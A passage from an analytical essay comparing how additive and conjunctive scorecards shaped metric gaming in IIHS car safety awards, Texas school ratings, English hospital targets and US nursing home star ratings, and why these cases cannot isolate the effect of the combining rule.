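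In 2017 the institute began publishing passenger-side ratings and added them to the requirements for its highest 2018 award. Ten of the first thirteen midsize cars it rated earned a good result. These were different models from the seven in the earlier study, and several makers may have already improved the passenger side, so comparing the two sets of results does not measure the effect of the new requirement. The results fit the expectation that makers protect what a test covers once the award depends on it.

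A similar pattern appeared in the back seat. Carmakers had spent years improving protection for people in the front, but when the IIHS added a rear-seat dummy to an older frontal test in 2022, only two of fifteen small SUVs earned a good rating, and nine were rated poor.

Nobody faked a result in either case. The driver's side really was safer, and reinforcing one side cost less than reinforcing both. The remedy was to add a test, because even a strictly conjunctive scorecard cannot protect a seat in a crash that no test covers.

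### Where the pressure went

The next table sets out the main distortion in each system and what seems to have attracted it.

| System | Rule | Main distortion | Attraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas schools | Lowest result | Exempting weak pupils | Raised several low results at once |
| English hospitals | Key targets as a gate | Altered times, neglected follow-up care | Closeness to a target, and missing metrics |
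| Nursing homes | Stars added to an inspection rating | Unreported injuries, doubtful diagnoses | Low cost of changing a form |
| Car awards | Good results on every test | Weak protection on the untested side | Missing metrics |

The model predicts that entrants game the metric that is easiest to game under an additive rule, and every metric on which they fall short under a conjunctive one. The Texas schools and the nursing homes broadly fit this prediction. Under a conjunctive rule, the schools had to deal with mathematics because it was their lowest result, while the nursing homes, under an additive rule, could ignore the inspection and improve their self-reported results.

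But a simpler explanation fits the pattern at least as well. Entrants faked the data they controlled, whichever rule applied. Ambulance services kept their own records of response times, and nursing homes filled in their own assessments. Texas set the tests, but schools influenced who took them. Car makers could not alter a crash test that the IIHS ran itself, and they responded with real but lopsided improvements. If these observations are right, having someone other than the entrants take the measurements may reduce faking more than changing the combining rule would, though it would not help with goals that nobody measures.

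### Why the cases cannot isolate the rule

These systems differ in nearly everything besides the combining rule, so comparing them would not isolate the rule's effect. A Low-Performing school risked closure and a hospital manager risked dismissal, while a car maker that missed an award lost some good publicity. The systems also differed in their inspections, the number of metrics and the skill of those being scored. Researchers studied them with methods that detect different things. For example, a spike in response times reveals altered records but not a missed follow-up appointment.

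The comparison between England and the rest of the United Kingdom is better, because hospitals in all four countries had a common history and similar funding. Bevan and Hood call it a natural experiment. But Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland lacked key targets, public shaming and direct rewards or sanctions, so the comparison tests England's whole approach. England might have had similar results with a scorecard that averaged its targets, if managers had faced equally severe threats.

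The ambulance target comes closest to a case where the rule changed but the metric stayed the same. The standard of 75% within eight minutes had existed for years before it became a key target, and performance jumped when it did, which strongly suggests that its new status mattered. But the ratings also brought publicity and put managers' jobs at risk at the same time, so it is unclear how much of the jump came from preventing other results from offsetting a missed target.

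Texas later changed its rule. In 2006 it required every sufficiently large student group to reach a standard in each subject, according to the Texas Education Agency. The standards for the Acceptable level were 60% in reading and 40% in mathematics. By 2014 the state had adopted a system that the agency's *Summary Document* (2014) calls a performance index framework. According to a federal report card from Keller ISD, a Texas school district, the state calculated the part of the 2023 rating that covers gaps between groups by multiplying the share of targets a school met in each component by that component's weight, then adding the points.

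The change greatly reduces how much one weak group can lower a school's rating. If a component has a weight of 30 and covers 20 targets, missing one lowers the score by 1.5 points, whereas in the 1990s a single miss could decide the whole rating. A school that would once have exempted three pupils to save its rating now has much less reason to exempt them, but also less reason to teach them.

This falls short of the ideal case mainly because Texas did not keep the same metrics. The 2006 standards used a different test from those of the 1990s, and the state later replaced that test too. By 2025, the Texas Education Agency was evaluating schools in three domains, including one for achievement across all subjects. A fall in exemptions after the switch could therefore have come from the new tests or from stricter rules on who had to take them.

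The nursing home formula has the same problem. Before July 2022, a home with four stars for staffing could earn an extra star if its staffing rating was higher than its inspection rating. CMS raised the requirement to five stars that month, which made it harder for staffing to make up for a weaker inspection result, but it also added measures of weekend staffing and staff turnover to the rating.

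The Texas rule on small groups offers a cleaner comparison. A low-scoring group could lower a school's rating by itself if it made up 11% of students, but not if it made up 9%. As a check, Deming and colleagues compared year groups at risk of a low rating with similar ones that were safe only because their lowest-scoring group was too small to count separately, and their results held up. This comparison isolates the effect of adding one requirement to a conjunctive rule while the tests and sanctions stay the same. It doesn't show how schools would have responded if the state had averaged the groups, because no Texas school faced that rule on those tests.
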